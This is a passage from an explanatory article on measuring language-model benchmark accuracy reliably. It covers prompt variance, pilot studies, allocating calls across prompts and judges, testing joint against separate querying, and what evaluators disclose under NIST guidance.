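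A conclusion counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the one based on human labels about whether a result is statistically significant. A p-value that crosses the usual threshold of 0.05 therefore counts as an error even if the estimated effect barely changes. Error rates approached 70% for results near that threshold, so the 31% is a poor estimate of how often conclusions about large effects would be misleading. However, Baumann and colleagues also found that models often got the size of a real effect wrong.

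Deliberate selection could produce wrong results much more often. By choosing among the models and prompts in the study, a researcher could have produced a false finding for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and reversed the direction of 68.3% of the real effects. Yet prompt design explained less than 1% of the differences in risk that the study's analysis could account for. Both results can be true because no style of prompt is reliably safe, and each new attempt is another chance to get a wrong answer. If every configuration had an independent 31% chance of error, at least one of ten would be wrong 98% of the time. Real configurations share many errors, so the actual probability would be lower. Like Cummins's results on simulated respondents, these findings are a good reason to ask researchers to report every configuration they tried.

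### From a target to a protocol

The first step is to define the target quantity in a sentence that names the questions, prompts and users it covers. "Accuracy on new questions of this kind, averaged over the ways our customers ask them" is specific enough to guide the later choices, unlike "how good the model is at medicine".

The next step is a pilot on a small sample of items. Messing recommends trying every combination of a few prompts, judges and settings that will vary in actual use. In one of Messing's tests, a pilot one-eighth the size of the full run led to the same broad advice about how to allocate calls. The pilot should have its own items, for the same reason that tuning should.

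The pilot's variance components then determine how to allocate the calls. The habit of running everything three times is questionable. On MMLU, asking each question three times under one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the plan based on a pilot, at the same cost. When a model does the scoring, more of the budget should go to using several judges, since averaging over them usually reduced the variance more than any other change in Messing's studies.

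Camuffo and colleagues' protocol for labelling texts nevertheless recommends many repeats. To give each text a single label, they suggest at least three paraphrases with ten runs each, and preferably up to five paraphrases with 20 runs each on two families of models. That is 30 to 200 calls per text, or up to 2 million for 10,000 texts. The repeats make sense if the researcher needs a dependable label for each text or wants to know which labels are borderline. A researcher who needs only the average over the texts can estimate it with far fewer calls by labelling more texts fewer times each.

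Their other advice applies more widely. They ask researchers to decide before collecting data how to combine conflicting answers and when to send a text to human coders. They also recommend keeping a fixed set of test items and rerunning it whenever the provider changes the model. For labels that will go into a statistical analysis, they want experts to label 5–10% of the texts so that the analyst can correct for the model's bias. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections reduced false findings to the intended rate but could increase the share of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points.

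The evaluator should settle the final list of prompts, and the rule for excluding a prompt, before seeing any scores on the final questions. Much of Messing's MMLU result, for example, depended on whether the fifth prompt was counted. A rule such as "exclude any prompt under which more than 2% of replies have no readable answer" is easy to defend if the evaluator set it in advance, but a rule added after the scores are known looks like a way of choosing prompts by their results.

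#### Checking joint answers against separate ones

Anyone who plans to put several questions in one prompt should first test on a sample whether the answers change when each question is asked separately. Camuffo and colleagues ran this comparison on one description of a new venture. Four models rated it from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, 30 times with all the criteria in one prompt and 30 times with each criterion in its own prompt. The ratings differed reliably for 31 of the 40 combinations of model and criterion. The typical shift was 3 or 4 points, and the largest was 15. Because the study used only one venture, it doesn't show whether asking about the criteria together would change how the models rank many ventures, which is usually what an investor wants to know.

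A sample of about 200 items is enough for a rough estimate of how often joint querying changes a decision. If 15% of the decisions in the sample change, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 10% to 20%. To interpret this rate, the evaluator also needs to know how many decisions change when the same protocol is rerun, and whether joint querying raises or lowers the overall share of positive decisions.

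### What evaluators disclose

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses data from 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, it distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider uncertainty interval, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST now wants evaluators to state which accuracy they mean and what their calculation assumes.

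NIST describes splitting variance into two parts, one from differences between questions and one from inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither part separately measures the effect of wording, so an evaluator who used one prompt throughout could follow this approach correctly and still get an interval that holds only for that prompt.

NIST also announced draft practical advice in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The voluntary guidance covers choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. NAAIMES builds on it and is more specific about records. It calls for evaluators to keep full logs of prompts and answers, the model version and provider, the settings, and every change to the prompts, with its reason and effect.

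Published results often fall short of this. Messing looked at ten benchmarks and found none that measured how much of its uncertainty came from prompts or temperature. SWE-bench and Tau-bench, two tests of AI agents, give scores without intervals. In its GPT-5 system card, an August 2025 document about the model's testing, OpenAI gives intervals based on repeated attempts at the same problems and acknowledges that they can be too narrow. These intervals show how much the score might change if OpenAI ran the same test again, but most readers want to know more than that.

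A full disclosure need not be long. This invented example reuses the variance figures from the earlier calculation of confidence intervals:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Accuracy on new questions of this kind, averaged over customers' wordings |
| Prompts | 20 wordings, drawn at random from customer requests before scoring began; full text attached |
| Design | 1,000 questions, 50 under each wording, one run each |
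| Query protocol | Each question in a fresh prompt |
| Model and settings | Name, version, provider, dates, temperature, reasoning effort |
| Scoring | A program reads the final answer; two people checked 100 replies; unreadable replies (0.4%) count as wrong |
| Everything tried | Three layouts, compared on 50 other questions |
| Result | 72%, with a 95% interval from 69% to 75% |
| Not measured | The score of each wording, since 50 questions are too few |

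### Cost and unrealistic prompts

An evaluation can estimate an average over many prompts without extra calls by dividing the questions among the prompts. The usual objection to using many prompts, that they cost too much, is therefore weak for an average. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated averages for OpenAI's models in much the same way, by drawing a random paraphrase for each question. It still takes time to collect the prompts and read some of the replies.

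Finding the best prompt takes more model calls, but a staged search reduces the number. Mizrahi and colleagues tried all of roughly 175 prompts on 10 questions, the best 100 on another 10, and the best 10 on the rest. With 100 questions, this takes 3,550 calls instead of 17,500. The search can discard a good prompt early by chance, and the winning prompt's score still needs to be checked on new questions.

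The objection is strongest for AI agents, where one attempt at one task can be expensive. NAAIMES treats the question of which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize as open. An evaluator who can afford only one prompt can still report an honest result by limiting the claim to that prompt. Testing two or three other prompts on a few tasks would show whether the result changes much with the prompt.

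A second objection is that many variants, such as the heavily mistyped questions in *Brittlebench*, are unrealistic. Evaluators can address this by drawing prompts from real requests, if they have records of them. Developers of a new product have no such records, so they have to guess how users will word their requests.

Machine-written paraphrases can also be wrong. When Mizrahi and colleagues checked theirs by hand, they rejected 10% for one benchmark and about 16% for another. Removing the rejected paraphrases hardly changed how models ranked by average, best or combined score, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. They did not test the ranking by worst score, which is the most exposed to bad paraphrases because one that garbles the task is likely to score lowest. Evaluators should therefore read the prompt that produced a worst score before reporting it.

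Strange prompts are still useful for measuring what a determined attacker could achieve, since an attacker has no reason to write like an ordinary user. The report should list those scores separately from the average for ordinary users.
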